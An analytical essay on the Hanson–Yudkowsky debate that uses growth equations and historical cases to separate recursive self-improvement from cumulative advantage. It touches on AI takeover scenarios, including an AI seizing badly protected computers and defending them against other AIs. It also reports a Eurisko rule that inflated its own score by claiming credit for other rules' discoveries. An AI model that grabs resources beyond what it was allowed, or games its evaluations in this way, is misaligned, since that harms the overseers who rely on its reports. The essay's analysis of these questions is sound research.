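On 1 December Yudkowsky made a stronger claim, that a process which feeds back on itself should "either flatline or blow up", with only an "extremely narrow" gap between. The square-root case falls in that gap, which is wide in a single equation because any power of y between 0 and 1 gives growth that neither stops nor explodes. This does not refute Yudkowsky, because he was thinking of a chain of several equations and relied on his reading of how brains and science had developed. But the substitution rule allows the middle cases, so he needs his reading of that history to rule them out.

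### Money from the sky

*Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008), posted on 5 December, begins with a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. Persuaded to invest, he buys a single $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and he spends the interest too. He thinks he has achieved recursion because he used his earnings to raise his earning power. But his income only rises from $100,000 a year to $100,500 and then stays there.

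The friend then offers to buy a $100 bond every year. Yudkowsky tested this by adding to the stock from outside and seeing whether the rate of progress rises. He imagined unexpectedly receiving $10,000. If he goes on buying $100 of bonds a year regardless, the windfall has no lasting effect on what he earns. If he habitually invests half of any money he finds, he buys $5,000 of bonds, which raises his income and the amount he will invest later.

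A process can pass the substitution rule and still make little difference. The friend next proposes to invest 0.1% of everything he earns, including the interest. Yudkowsky accepted this as a feedback loop, but an extremely weak one. At 5% interest, it would take almost 14,000 years to double the friend's income. If he instead starts with $100,000 in bonds and reinvests 80% of the interest, his holdings grow by 4% a year and double in less than 18 years. The same form of equation describes both cases, but only the second is useful to him. The post's title needs the words "sustained" and "strong" because neither follows from the substitution rule.

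### Engineers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky then turned to Moore's Law, which he took to mean that computing power doubles about every eighteen months. A commenter, Tim Tyler, had suggested that this was already a process of self-improvement, because engineers use computers to design computers. Yudkowsky applied his test to the chip manufacturer Intel. He asked how much progress would slow if its engineers had only computers from 1998, and how much it would speed up if they had computers from 2018, sealed so that nobody could learn from their design. He guessed that the doubling time would change only slightly, perhaps to nineteen months in the first case and seventeen in the second. He thought computing power was not what held the engineers back.

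For contrast, he imagined that the engineers were themselves software running on the chips they designed. Everyone else on Earth runs on the same chips, and robots keep pace with them, so that experiments and factories speed up along with thought. If computer speed used to rise as e^t, where t is calendar time, it now rises as e^y, where y is the time the engineers experience. Since y passes faster on faster chips,

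dy/dt = e^y.

This is the last row of the table, in which y reaches infinity in a finite time. The first doubling takes eighteen months. The engineers then think twice as fast, so their next eighteen months of work take nine calendar months. The doubling after that takes four and a half months, and however many doublings follow, the total never exceeds 36 months. If the chips improve continuously instead of in steps, y reaches infinity after about 26 months.

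Yudkowsky said that physics would prevent an infinite amount of computing in a finite time, and that progress might stall well before that limit. But faster thinking would also shorten a stall. For example, chip designers working at human speed might have been stuck for ten years from 2020. If their minds had been running on their own chips since 2008, then after eight doublings in chip speed they would be thinking 256 times as fast, and the same stall would last two weeks.

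The windfall test now gives a very different result. The engineers work 64 times as fast if someone hands them chips that are six doublings ahead, so they need about seven weeks to do the nine years of research required to make such chips themselves.

Yudkowsky said the scenario was not "the tiniest bit realistic" and thought it missed the most interesting possibility, because the engineers become faster but no smarter. Since everyone on the planet speeds up together, his clearest example of strong recursion gives nobody an advantage over anyone else.

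### The former Intel engineer

Yudkowsky had invited anyone from Intel to correct him, and a commenter he addressed as Jed did. Jed had worked at Intel, including two years in the part that develops manufacturing processes. He wrote that more computing power led to faster progress, that the relation was probably close to linear, and that "the multiplier is not small".

Jed gave two examples. In the first, engineers use physical simulations to find the slowest routes through a chip's circuits, which determine its speed, and to check their repairs. Better simulations let them leave smaller safety margins, and computing power usually limited how good the simulations were. In the second, a colleague had worked out how to watch a chip in operation with an electron microscope. The method required a lot of specially written software, and it revealed the cause of serious manufacturing problems that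 no one had been able to diagnose.

Yudkowsky had suggested in an earlier comment that Intel could make up for old computers by using many of them at once. Jed replied that few people could write software that made good use of many processors, and that changing such software was even harder. Yudkowsky asked for a figure, and Jed estimated that design cycles would run hundreds of times faster on computers from ten years in the future. Jed had never designed manufacturing processes, and that work requires many physical experiments, so he conservatively assumed that faster computers would not speed it up at all. Manufacturing limits how many transistors fit on a chip, so his estimate does not imply that Moore's Law would run hundreds of times faster.

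This is one man's recollection, and he admitted at the end of his first comment that he didn't really know how much difference computing power made. It is still better evidence than Yudkowsky's guess. Yudkowsky thanked him and wrote that he'd had "no idea" Intel depended so heavily on simulating the physics of its chips.

Tyler raised a different problem with the test. He agreed that Intel's chips might do little for Intel directly. But they also help people elsewhere who write software, design other components and publish information, all of which Intel's engineers then use. Giving better computers to Intel alone would not show the strength of that wider loop. A loop may be strong across the whole economy but weak within any one company, so the result of an intervention depends on where one draws the boundary of the system.

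### Hanson's objection

Hanson thought that Yudkowsky was using "recursive" in more than one way. If it means that growth accelerates, he wrote, then nobody yet knows whether a given case, such as sped-up people researching how to speed up, is recursive. If it means a loop of growth factors in which each encourages the next, the loop may be obvious, but whether growth accelerates is still unknown. He also complained that the model was extremely stark and left out what even the simplest standard growth models include.

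Yudkowsky rejected both definitions and pointed to the substitution rule. Hanson then wondered how Engelbart could have been "not recursive enough", since such a rule either applies or doesn't. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart had lacked a strong, sustained loop because his inventions had not sped up his engineering enough to produce more inventions of the same sort. Hanson thought this sounded like the loop of growth factors again, and remarked that he saw no differential equations in the discussion of Intel.

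In his last reply on the subject, Yudkowsky described recursion as a difference between versions of a system rather than something true or false of a system. He contrasted a version of Intel in which much better or worse computers would tremendously change the pace of progress with one in which they would have only "small fractional effects". Hanson answered that he did not know how to distinguish tremendous effects from fractional ones, and did not see how to extend the distinction to realistic models even if Yudkowsky could define it in a very simple one. The exchange ends there in the version that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted.

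Hanson was right that a loop and accelerating growth are different things, as Yudkowsky's own examples show. The compiler has a loop, but its gains shrink with every pass. The friend who buys a $100 bond every year sees his income rise by $5 each year, so his total earnings curve upwards, but a windfall changes nothing because there is no loop. The intervention test, which detects the loop, would have been a better definition of recursion than the substitution rule. Yudkowsky could have avoided much of the confusion by starting with it.

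The lack of a line between "tremendous" and "fractional" is a smaller problem than Hanson made it, because the test can give a number rather than a yes or no. Yudkowsky guessed that computers about a hundred times faster would shorten Intel's doubling time from eighteen months to seventeen. That means each doubling of computer speed raises the pace of progress by slightly less than 1%. If the engineers ran on their own chips, each doubling would raise it by 100%. If these ratios held forever, computing speed would become infinite after about 175 years in the first case and 26 months in the second. These figures aren't forecasts, but the equations have the same form, so the two versions of Intel differ in degree and nobody has to decide where recursion begins.

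The rest of Hanson's objection is harder to answer. A realistic system has many inputs, and a large increase in one may do little if the others stay the same. Yudkowsky avoided this problem by speeding up the robots and factories along with the engineers, but Jed's account of Intel included physical experiments that faster computers would not speed up. The test's numerical result depends on which inputs change and how long everyone has to adapt.

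It also describes only one moment. Jed observed that Intel's design cycles had stayed about the same length while its chips became hundreds of times more complex, because the added complexity used up the added computing power. If he was right, losing the new computers would have slowed Intel badly, even though having them had not shortened its design cycles. Similarly, an AI that does AI research might depend heavily on its own earlier improvements, yet its progress could be no faster than before if each improvement made the next one correspondingly harder to find.

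## How the two differ: a model with two competitors

Recursion relates a system's rate of improvement to the level it has already reached, so one can test for it in a single system. Cumulative advantage requires at least two competitors because it relates a competitor's later success to its position among its rivals. Lynn and Espy (2021), in *Cumulative advantage*, state explicitly that the process concerns differences between the paths of a group's members and that no single member's path can show it.

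The two notions therefore differ, but one may cause the other. A small model illustrates when it does. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky proposed this model, and its numbers don't measure any real system.

### When each keeps its own gains

Two competitors each improve according to

dx/dt = a·x^p.

Here x is a competitor's capability, and a is a constant that sets the speed. The feedback exponent, p, determines how the rate of improvement depends on the capability already reached. Both competitors have a = 1, but the leader starts with a capability of 1.1 and the follower with 1. Neither can use the other's improvements, so each one's rate depends only on its own capability.

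If x₀ is the starting capability, the solutions for three values of p are:

- p = 0.5: x = (√x₀ + t/2)²
- p = 1: x = x₀·e^t
- p = 2: x = 1/(1/x₀ − t)

For example, with p = 2 and t = 0.5, the follower has reached 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 and the leader 1/(0.909 − 0.5) ≈ 2.44, so the leader is 22% ahead.

| p | Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| any | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
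| 0.5 | 10 | 36.59 | 36 | 1.016 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 10 | 24,229 | 22,026 | 1.1 | 2,203 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.44 | 2 | 1.22 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 | 100 |

The last row comes just before t ≈ 0.909, when the leader's curve becomes infinite. The follower's curve becomes infinite at t = 1. No real system can do this, so the equation must stop being accurate before either curve reaches that point.

The absolute gap grows in all three cases, but a growing gap doesn't always mean the leader is pulling away. At p = 0.5 the leader ends up less than 2% ahead, which would hardly decide a contest. The ratio depends on percentage growth, and dividing the growth equation by x gives a percentage rate of x^(p − 1). At p = 0.5 the leader's rate starts about 5% lower than the follower's, at p = 1 the two are equal, and at p = 2 the leader's starts 10% higher. So the ratio grows only if p is above 1, which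 is also the threshold for the exponent g in the urn model.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to national economies. Forethought expects advanced AI to make growth speed up over time and models this with an equation in which p is 2. The larger economy then grows faster, and its share of world output approaches 100%, if the countries neither trade nor copy each other's technology.

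### A better follower

So far the competitors differ only in where they start. The equation was used earlier in research on the origin of life, where x is the concentration of a self-copying molecule and different molecules copy themselves at different speeds. Karev and Koonin (2013), in *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain*, give the usual names for the outcomes, which are "survival of everybody" when p is below 1, survival of the fittest when p is exactly 1, and "survival of the common" when p is above 1.

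Suppose the follower's a is 1% higher than the leader's. At p = 1, the follower overtakes after about 9.5 units of time, and its lead then grows without limit. At p = 0.5, it overtakes at about the same time but never gets more than about 2% ahead. At p = 2, it never overtakes, because the leader's curve becomes infinite first. The follower would overtake in that case only if its a were more than 10% higher from the start.

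Catching up also gets harder as the lead grows. If the follower waits until the leader is 11 times as capable, it needs an a more than 11 times as high as the leader's. *Hypercycle* describes this effect in rings of molecules that help each other replicate. Once one ring dominates, even a ring with a much higher growth rate can hardly replace it. When p is above 1, the competitor in front therefore has an advantage, even if it got there only by luck.

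The convergence at p = 0.5 depends on both competitors having the same exponent. If the leader's p is 0.5 and the follower's is 1, the follower overtakes at about t = 0.6, and the ratio then grows without limit in its favour. Kovács, Barabás and colleagues (2026), in *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators*, found a similar result in a more detailed model of self-copying molecules. They argue that "survival of everybody" is partly an artefact of the simple equation. In that equation, when p is below 1, a molecule's percentage growth rate becomes infinite as its concentration approaches zero, so nothing can die out. In their own model, some slower-growing kinds died out, and a single exponentially growing kind could take over the community.

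### The lead time stays the same

Lead time is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current position. In the original model, where the two competitors differ only in their starting points, lead time is constant for every value of p.

At p = 2 the follower takes about 0.091 units of time to get from 1 to 1.1. It is then exactly where the leader began, and it obeys the same equation, so from that moment it retraces the leader's path. If T is the time the follower needs to get from 1 to 1.1, then for every t

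follower(t + T) = leader(t).

The proof doesn't use the value of p. It works for any rule under which a competitor's rate depends only on its own present capability, as long as both competitors follow the same rule. T is about 0.098 at p = 0.5, 0.095 at p = 1 and 0.091 at p = 2.

At t = 0.9 the leader, at 110, is 11 times as capable as the follower, at 10, but the follower is also growing very fast. It doubles to 20 in 0.05 units of time, to 40 in another 0.025 and to 80 in another 0.0125. It reaches the leader's earlier level of 110 after a total of 0.091 units.

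A fixed delay represents a growing gap in capability. A three-month lead is a much larger advantage if capability doubles several times in those three months.

Now suppose that at p = 2 each competitor stops growing when it reaches 100, perhaps because of a physical limit. The leader reaches 100 at about t = 0.899, when the follower is still below 10. The follower reaches 100 at about t = 0.99, so the leader's tenfold advantage disappears within about 0.091 units of time.

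The leader might use that time to stop the follower. The proof then fails, because the follower's rate no longer depends only on its own capability. The equation in *Hypercycle* keeps the total fixed by removing material from every competitor in proportion to its size. With p = 2 the ratio still grows, but the follower shrinks from the start and never reaches 1.1, so the lead time is infinite. In the comments that he and Hanson reprinted, Yudkowsky describes an AI that takes over badly protected computers and defends them against other AIs. This is the same kind of contest, because the AI's rivals can't follow the same path later when the computers are no longer available.

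Lead time is also better than the ratio because it doesn't depend on how capability is measured. If someone measures the square root of x instead of x, then at p = 0.5 both competitors improve at a constant rate, with no sign of feedback, and the leader's initial advantage is about 5% instead of 10%. The lead time is still 0.098. Intelligence has no natural unit, unlike money and computing power, so the claim that an AI has a p above 1 means little until someone specifies what x measures.

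### A common pool

Now suppose that both competitors share everything they learn, and that each improves at a rate set by their average capability, m. With p = 2, the equation for each of them is

dx/dt = m².

The average starts at 1.05 and becomes infinite at about t = 0.952. Both competitors gain the same amount at every moment, so the gap between them stays at 0.1 and their ratio tends to 1 as progress accelerates without limit. At t = 0.5 they are at 2.26 and 2.16, a ratio of 1.046. At t = 0.9 they are at 19.14 and 19.04, a ratio of 1.005. The lead time shrinks from 0.083 at the start to about 0.0003 at t = 0.9.

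In this version, sharing makes the leader much less capable than it would otherwise be. At t = 0.9 its capability is 19 instead of 110, while the follower's is 19 instead of 10. The leader improves more slowly because the average capability is lower than its own. If the competitors' work is complementary, so that each improves at a rate set by the square of their sum, both capabilities become infinite at about t = 0.24. The leader then becomes much more capable than it would alone, even though its relative lead disappears. It would share in this case if it wanted to be as capable as possible, but not if it cared only about staying ahead.

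Forethought raises the same issue as an objection to its own argument. If countries trade extensively, the trading bloc grows as a unit, rather than each country growing separately. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. It could outgrow any other single country, but if the rest of the world traded as one bloc, that bloc would have three quarters of output and would outgrow the United States. On this simple model, a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else combined.

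If each shared discovery raises both competitors' capability by the same percentage, the ratio stays at 1.1 despite the sharing. This is roughly what happens in Yudkowsky's scenario where everyone on Earth runs on the same chips, since each new generation speeds everyone up by the same factor.

Some of what real competitors learn leaks out after a delay, so their gains are neither fully private nor fully shared. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI research as a network through which improvements spread between laboratories, firms and nations. It distinguishes policies that mainly change the pace of development from those that change the recursive process or the network. A policy that changes the network could change who benefits from recursion without weakening the recursive process.

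### A test for each property

When gains are private, p does two jobs. It determines how progress accelerates, and it also determines how the two competitors divide that progress between them. The common pool shows that these are separate. One can separate them in general by letting the total improvement per unit of time follow any rule at all and giving the leader the share

L^g / (L^g + F^g),

where L and F are the leader's and the follower's capabilities. This is the formula from the urn model. With private gains g equals p, because the two competitors' rates are L^p and F^p. In the common pool g is zero, so they split the gains equally however fast those gains arrive. The urn is the reverse, because g can take any value there but nothing accelerates.

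Recursion determines how the two competitors' total gain in capability depends on the capability already reached, and cumulative advantage determines how that gain is divided between them. As in the urn, the ratio of their capabilities widens only if g is above 1. Since dominance requires a widening ratio, a test for dominance should measure whether the ratio is widening.

The test for recursion is Yudkowsky's intervention test, applied to a competitor that is cut off from its rivals. The competitor is recursive if a windfall of improvements makes it improve faster. The test for cumulative advantage starts with two equal competitors and gives an early success to one chosen at random. There is cumulative advantage if that competitor's share of later gains is larger than its share of what the two already have.

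Everyday examples exist for all four combinations.

| | Cumulative advantage | No cumulative advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recursion | Two savers reinvest their interest at a bank that pays higher rates on larger balances | Two savers reinvest through a joint account and split the interest equally |
| No recursion | Passers-by choose the fuller of two restaurants, and the food never changes | Two people each buy one lottery ticket a week |

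Two savers with separate accounts at the same interest rate are on the boundary. Their savings grow recursively, but the ratio between the two balances stays the same.

The restaurants show why the recursion test has to remove the rivals. While both are open, a restaurant with more diners tonight attracts more tomorrow, but this loop only moves customers from one restaurant to the other. If it were the only restaurant in town, everyone would eat there anyway, and a few extra diners tonight would make no difference.

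A record of wins alone may not be enough to tell the two properties apart. *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* (Oliveira, 2018) uses an older mathematical result that makes this precise. Suppose that two bins fill with balls independently, and that a bin holding n balls waits a random time, averaging 1/n^p, for its next one. Each bin is recursive, and neither affects the other. The order in which the balls arrive has exactly the same statistics as in a contest where the bins compete for one ball a round, with g equal to p. One can tell the two cases apart only by recording the arrival times or by removing a competitor and seeing what happens to the other.

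This result also explains how a follower can lose every later round in the urn while the lead time stays fixed in the model. When p is above 1, the winning bin receives infinitely many balls in a finite time, all before the losing bin's next ball. The losing bin therefore never wins another round, although its next ball still arrives in clock time. Oliveira calls these later arrivals "ghost events" because they happen in the version with clocks but not in the urn.

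The urn model includes luck, which the growth equation leaves out. If g is 2 and the leader has 11 balls against 10, its chance of winning every round from some point onwards is only about 65%. With 1,100 balls against 1,000, the chance is more than 99.9%. Oliveira proved in general that a competitor with more than half of a large number of balls will very probably keep close to its present share or increase it. So the growth equation predicts the outcome well if a 10% lead comes from many small successes, but poorly if it comes from one or two large ones.

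### Three answers

Recursive self-improvement and cumulative advantage are different, because each can occur without the other. Savings in the joint account grow exponentially without either saver pulling ahead, and one of the restaurants pulls ahead without either improving. Hanson's reply to Yudkowsky passed straight from recursivity to cumulative advantage, so it is natural to read him as equating the two, though he may not have meant to. That view is reasonable for someone listing what separates the best competitor from the rest, because a loop then matters only if it affects the distance between competitors, and a firm that turns wins into resources and resources into further wins already has a loop.

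Yudkowsky listed recursivity as a separate factor, and the same two examples support him. But he defined it as a speed, and a faster loop doesn't widen the ratio if everyone has it. Doubling a for both competitors makes everything happen in half the time. At p = 2, the leader is still 11 times as capable when the follower reaches 10, but its lead time is half as long. Speed widens the ratio when one competitor's loop is faster than the other's. At p = 1, a leader whose a is 10% higher goes from 1.1 times the follower's capability to about three times by t = 10. Yudkowsky seems to have had such differences in mind in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, where he wrote that any stronger recursion would "easily outrun" his friend's habit of investing 0.1% of his earnings. But then the lead comes from a difference between the competitors' designs, which his list already included as structure variance.

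The third answer is that recursion is a mechanism that can produce cumulative advantage. Between competitors with equally good loops, it does so when p is above 1 and the gains are excludable, meaning that their owner can keep others from using them. This is the best of the three answers. It explains why the two men talked past each other, since Yudkowsky was thinking about the shape of one system's growth curve and Hanson about the gaps between several systems. Yudkowsky stated a version of the excludability condition when he commented separately that anyone can use a design unless patents prevent it, but he didn't connect it to recursivity.

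The model also makes Hanson's challenge about tool teams more precise. If an AI project and a human tool team have the same p and lose the same proportion of their gains to rivals, they have the same cumulative advantage. Anyone who thinks the AI is more likely to dominate has to show that its p is higher, that its gains are easier to keep, or that it has an advantage unrelated to recursion.

Cumulative advantage does not require the two conditions, since the restaurants meet neither. The conditions also do not guarantee dominance, because a follower that is left alone still reaches the same capability one lead time later. p may also change as capability grows. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) leaves open whether self-improvement would be hyperbolic, which corresponds to a p above 1, or would fizzle out fairly quickly. If p starts above 1 and later falls below it for both competitors, the ratio of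 the leader's capability to the follower's first grows and then shrinks, and the leader's greatest advantage depends on how much capability it gains before the change.

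## Brains, farming, industry, Engelbart and Eurisko as test cases

Based on the model, we can ask of any historical case whether a competitor's output increased its ability to improve and whether the leader kept the gains. The answers vary considerably across the cases Hanson and Yudkowsky debated, which range from the origin of life to a computer program of the early 1980s.

### The first replicator

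Yudkowsky thought that the world had been taken over twice, first by a self-copying molecule and later by human brains. In the posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted, he wrote that before life began, nothing built on earlier success. A star that burned unusually long did not make the next star more likely to do so. The first replicator changed this because it made errors when it copied itself. A few of the faulty copies were better at copying, so they became more common and made errors of their own.

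He argued that this search mattered far more than the amount of living matter. If someone had replaced the first few tons of primitive replicators with a few dozen modern cells, Earth would have had much less life, but that life would have been billions of years further ahead and would soon have made up the lost mass.

The original molecule's output clearly fed back into the search, since its copies carried out the next round. Later products, such as sex and the accurate storage of information in DNA, improved the search itself. The gains also stayed with living things, but only because nonliving things such as mountains and tidal pools were not competing for them. Yudkowsky remarked that there was nobody outside to share improvements with. If there were rival replicators, they left no trace, so we can't tell how large the winner's lead was or whether luck decided it. The original molecule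 did not remain dominant, because its descendants replaced it. Yudkowsky wrote that evolution was really what took over the world. Hanson accepted this history, but it is an odd precedent for dominance by one system.

### Why chimpanzees fell behind

Yudkowsky presented the case of brains as a dialogue between two observers who have watched evolution but never seen intelligence. One expects early hominids to transform the planet. The other asks why chimpanzees, which share about 95% of their genome with hominids, would not keep up, or at least trade ideas with them. The first answers that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee would take more effort than the chimpanzee's contribution would be worth. He is less sure why such a small difference between brains should matter so much. He suggests that learning may compound during childhood, that slightly better abstraction may lead to much better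 ideas, or that a mind may achieve little until it passes some threshold.

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky suggested that hominids who modelled each other learned to model themselves, which helped them develop language. In his account, language then led to politics, which rewarded those who could outwit others. He called this an unoriginal guess and said he knew of nobody who could answer the question with authority.

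Experiments support part of his account. For *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged about two and a half. The two groups did about equally well on problems involving space, quantities and causes, but the children were much better at learning from others. For *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012), Lewis Dean and colleagues used a puzzle box with three stages, each building on the last. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage. In most groups of children, at least two reached it within two and a half hours, by teaching and imitating each other. Chimpanzees can still learn from one another to some extent. In 2024 Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues reported that some chimpanzees learned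 from trained companions how to work a box that none had worked out alone.

A small difference in learning can produce a large difference in accumulated knowledge. Suppose each generation invents ten techniques and passes on 90% of what it knows. Its stock settles at 100 techniques, because it then forgets as many as it invents. If it passes on 99%, the stock settles at 1,000. The same calculation gave the self-optimising compiler its ceiling. Because the stock levels off in both cases, a tenfold gap between two species does not require runaway growth in either.

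Human output did feed back into human ability, but mostly through culture. People built on what earlier people had learned, including how to teach, while natural selection continued to shape their brains. Yudkowsky reserved "recursion" for a mind that redesigns the machinery it thinks with, so the rise of humans, his main precedent for a takeover by minds, was not recursive by his definition.

Early modern humans may have prevailed over Neanderthals because they were better connected, rather than because of a few exceptional minds. Econlib's *Pin Factory 40000 BC*, a blog post, cites genetic evidence that early modern humans in Europe found mates well outside their own bands about 35,000 years ago, whereas Neanderthals lived in smaller and more isolated groups. This is thin evidence for a broad claim, but if it holds up, it fits Hanson's emphasis on large communities.

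Hanson argued that chimpanzees got none of the gains because useful genes rarely cross from one species to another, so the crucial change in the brain could spread only as humans themselves spread. Ideas pass between people much more easily. Yudkowsky replied that an AI's gains would lie in its mental machinery, and that a human could not simply install a better algorithm in his own cortex. Hanson asked why the other AIs could not use that algorithm. Yudkowsky was comparing the AI with humans, while Hanson was comparing it with other AIs. The chimpanzees are a reasonable precedent for AIs leaving humans behind, but a poor one for a single AI leaving behind others that could run the same software.

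### What the pioneers gained

In *History of Transition Inequality*, published in June 2008, five months before the debate, Hanson compared how much each great transition favoured those who went first. These are his figures.

| Transition | What the pioneers gained |
| --- | --- |
| Multicellular life | A lineage that was probably tiny came to dominate the metabolism of life on Earth |
| Humans | At most a few thousand people were the ancestors of everyone now alive |
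| Farming | In Europe, Africa and Bali, about 20–50% of the later population descended from incoming farmers |
| Industry | Western Europe had 18% of the world's people in 1500, and probably no more than half of people today descend from them |

The next day, in *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson gave reasons why the advantage might have shrunk. People had become better at sharing information, so a new method could spread without its inventors displacing everyone else. Competitors had also come to depend on each other. Britain started the industrial revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained more relative to outsiders.

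Hanson's remaining reason was the number of generations that fit into the time the economy takes to double, which matters if pioneers keep their lead for a fixed fraction of that time. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson estimated the doubling time at about 250,000 years for hunters, 900 for farmers and 15 for industry. At 25 years to a generation, that is 10,000 generations, then 36, then less than one. Hanson acknowledged that this part of the argument depends on generation times, and software could reverse it. He expected output to double every week to a month after the next transition. An AI that copied itself every hour would go through about 700 generations in a month.

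Farming and industry both had feedback loops. Farmers' surpluses supported specialists, and Yudkowsky thought that one person who spends a lifetime on a subject adds more to it than a hundred farmers who occasionally think about it. Steam engines drained the mines that supplied their coal. But Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) fitted two million years of world output with a series of eras, each with steady exponential growth roughly a hundred times faster than in the era before. Exponential growth corresponds to a p of 1, at which competitors with equally good loops keep the same ratio. On this account, the pioneers pulled ahead because they switched to a faster mode first, and their relative lead stopped growing once others had switched too, so its size depended on how quickly others could copy them.

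Some of Hanson's figures now look doubtful. In *Parallel Palaeogenomic Transects Reveal Complex Genetic History of Early European Farmers* (2017), Mark Lipson and colleagues studied the DNA of 180 prehistoric people from Hungary, Germany and Spain. They found that the early farmers descended mostly from migrants of Anatolian ancestry, and that local hunter-gatherers contributed a larger share of ancestry only later. So farming spread through much of Europe largely by displacement, and the contrast with earlier human expansions is weaker than Hanson thought.

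The number of descendants is also a poor measure of how much industry's pioneers gained, because families in rich countries began to have fewer children. A commenter on Hanson's post objected that the relevant inequality was in power. Philip Hoffman reports in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015) that Europeans had gained control of 84% of the globe by 1914. That is hard to call a modest advantage, though industry cannot account for all of it, because Europeans already held about 35% in 1800, before most of Europe had industrialised.

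### Firms, countries and a continent

Whether industrialization produced a dominant winner depends on whether one compares individuals, firms, countries or continents. No steam engine owner used the machine to take over the world, but industrialization made some firms rich, let a few countries dominate many others, and made one continent dominant worldwide.

The differences fit Hanson's point about leaks. Workers and designs moved easily between neighbouring mills, less easily between countries, and least easily between continents. To stop both from leaving, Britain banned skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824 and restricted machinery exports until 1843. Samuel Slater left anyway in 1789, having memorized the design of English cotton machinery, and helped build a working mill in Rhode Island.

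If AI companies leak information to each other as English mills did, a group of them, rather than a single company, could come to dominate. But another of Hanson's commenters doubted that information would keep getting leakier, because a company can keep an AI's code on its own server, whereas anyone can take apart a plough or a loom.

### Engelbart's plan

Engelbart set out his plan in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report for the Stanford Research Institute. He treated a person and their tools, language, methods and training as a single system that computers could improve. To show how much tools matter, he tied a pencil to a brick and timed how much longer it took to write the same words. His own team would be among the first users, so whatever it built to help people think would also help it build the next version. He called this strategy bootstrapping.

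The team did work this way, writing its programs and reports on the system it was developing. In December 1968, Engelbart demonstrated that system to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. He showed them hypertext, video conferencing and the computer mouse, which the public had not seen before. In the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Several of its members moved to Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, whose work later influenced the Apple Macintosh. Engelbart recalled that the institute had licensed the mouse to Apple for about $40,000.

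Hanson considered this as good a test of UberTool as anyone could expect. Engelbart saw early what computers could do, knew in detail what the tools would look like, and led a skilled team for years. Yet the tools do not seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much, since he would still have lacked the thousands of small insights that good tools need.

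Yudkowsky replied in "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive" that Engelbart had underestimated how much of thinking happens out of sight. A word processor makes it easier to move sentences around, but the writer still has to come up with them. If Engelbart's estimate of how much writing effort goes into handling the typewriter was ten times too high, an expected gain of 20% would really be 2%. The same would apply to designing better computers, so each improvement would contribute little to the next.

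He then compared the team with everyone else. If a new tool makes a team 50% more productive, and this leads to further gains of 10% and then 1%, the team does the work of about 1.67 teams. If the outside world has a thousand times as many brains, the team's share of all the work rises from about 0.1% to 0.17%. Most of the progress it uses will still come from outside. If it creates only 1% of that progress, making its own work 50% more productive speeds up the total by 0.5%, which Yudkowsky thought would be too small to notice. Whether a company in this position keeps the tool or sells it to everyone, it can't pull far ahead of the world.

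Yudkowsky and Hanson nearly agree on this last point, because both thought a small team gets most of its progress from other people. But Yudkowsky held that this would change if the tool were itself a mind that could take over more and more of the outside world's intellectual work. He thus answers Hanson's challenge by naming something an AI might do that UberTool could not. His answer does not settle whether such a mind could find the thousands of small insights without the many users who, in Hanson's account, help produce them.

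Engelbart's record isn't enough to tell which of the two readings is right. Neither man had measured how much the system sped up the team's own toolmaking, and the experiment ended early because it lost funding. Yudkowsky's percentages are illustrative, and he admitted that he was inferring a lot from a single paper. The feedback seems to have been weak, and the gains also spread to Xerox, Apple and everyone who now uses a mouse, so we can't tell from this case what would have happened if only one of these had been true.

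### Eurisko

Eurisko came closer to recursion in Yudkowsky's sense. Douglas Lenat built it at Stanford after an earlier program, AM, had stalled. AM explored mathematics using heuristics, rules of thumb about which ideas were worth investigating. Lenat and Brown write in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that AM's main limitation was that it could not find powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. The obvious remedy was to treat heuristics as another field to explore.

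This proved difficult. AM stored mathematical concepts as short pieces of code in the programming language Lisp, and a small change to one often gave another meaningful concept, but small changes to a heuristic's code mostly gave nonsense. Lenat therefore broke concepts and heuristics into labelled "slots", so that changing one slot was more likely to produce something sensible. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* gives the example of an energy gun in a war game. One slot lists the kinds of thing it is, including an offensive and a defensive weapon, and another records where to find its firing range. Since heuristics had the same form, Eurisko could apply them to each other. For instance, it began with a rule to investigate extreme cases and moved on to cases close to the extremes.

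Eurisko could also raise a rule's score without improving the rule. Lenat reported that one new rule earned almost the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable.

Eurisko's best-known success was in a tournament for the game Traveller, in which players design fleets of spaceships within a fixed budget. Its fleet of many slow, heavily armoured ships won the national championship in 1981. The organisers changed the rules the following year, and Eurisko won again. *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, by Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, describes three experiments that used Eurisko to design three-dimensional microelectronic devices and produced some novel designs and design rules.

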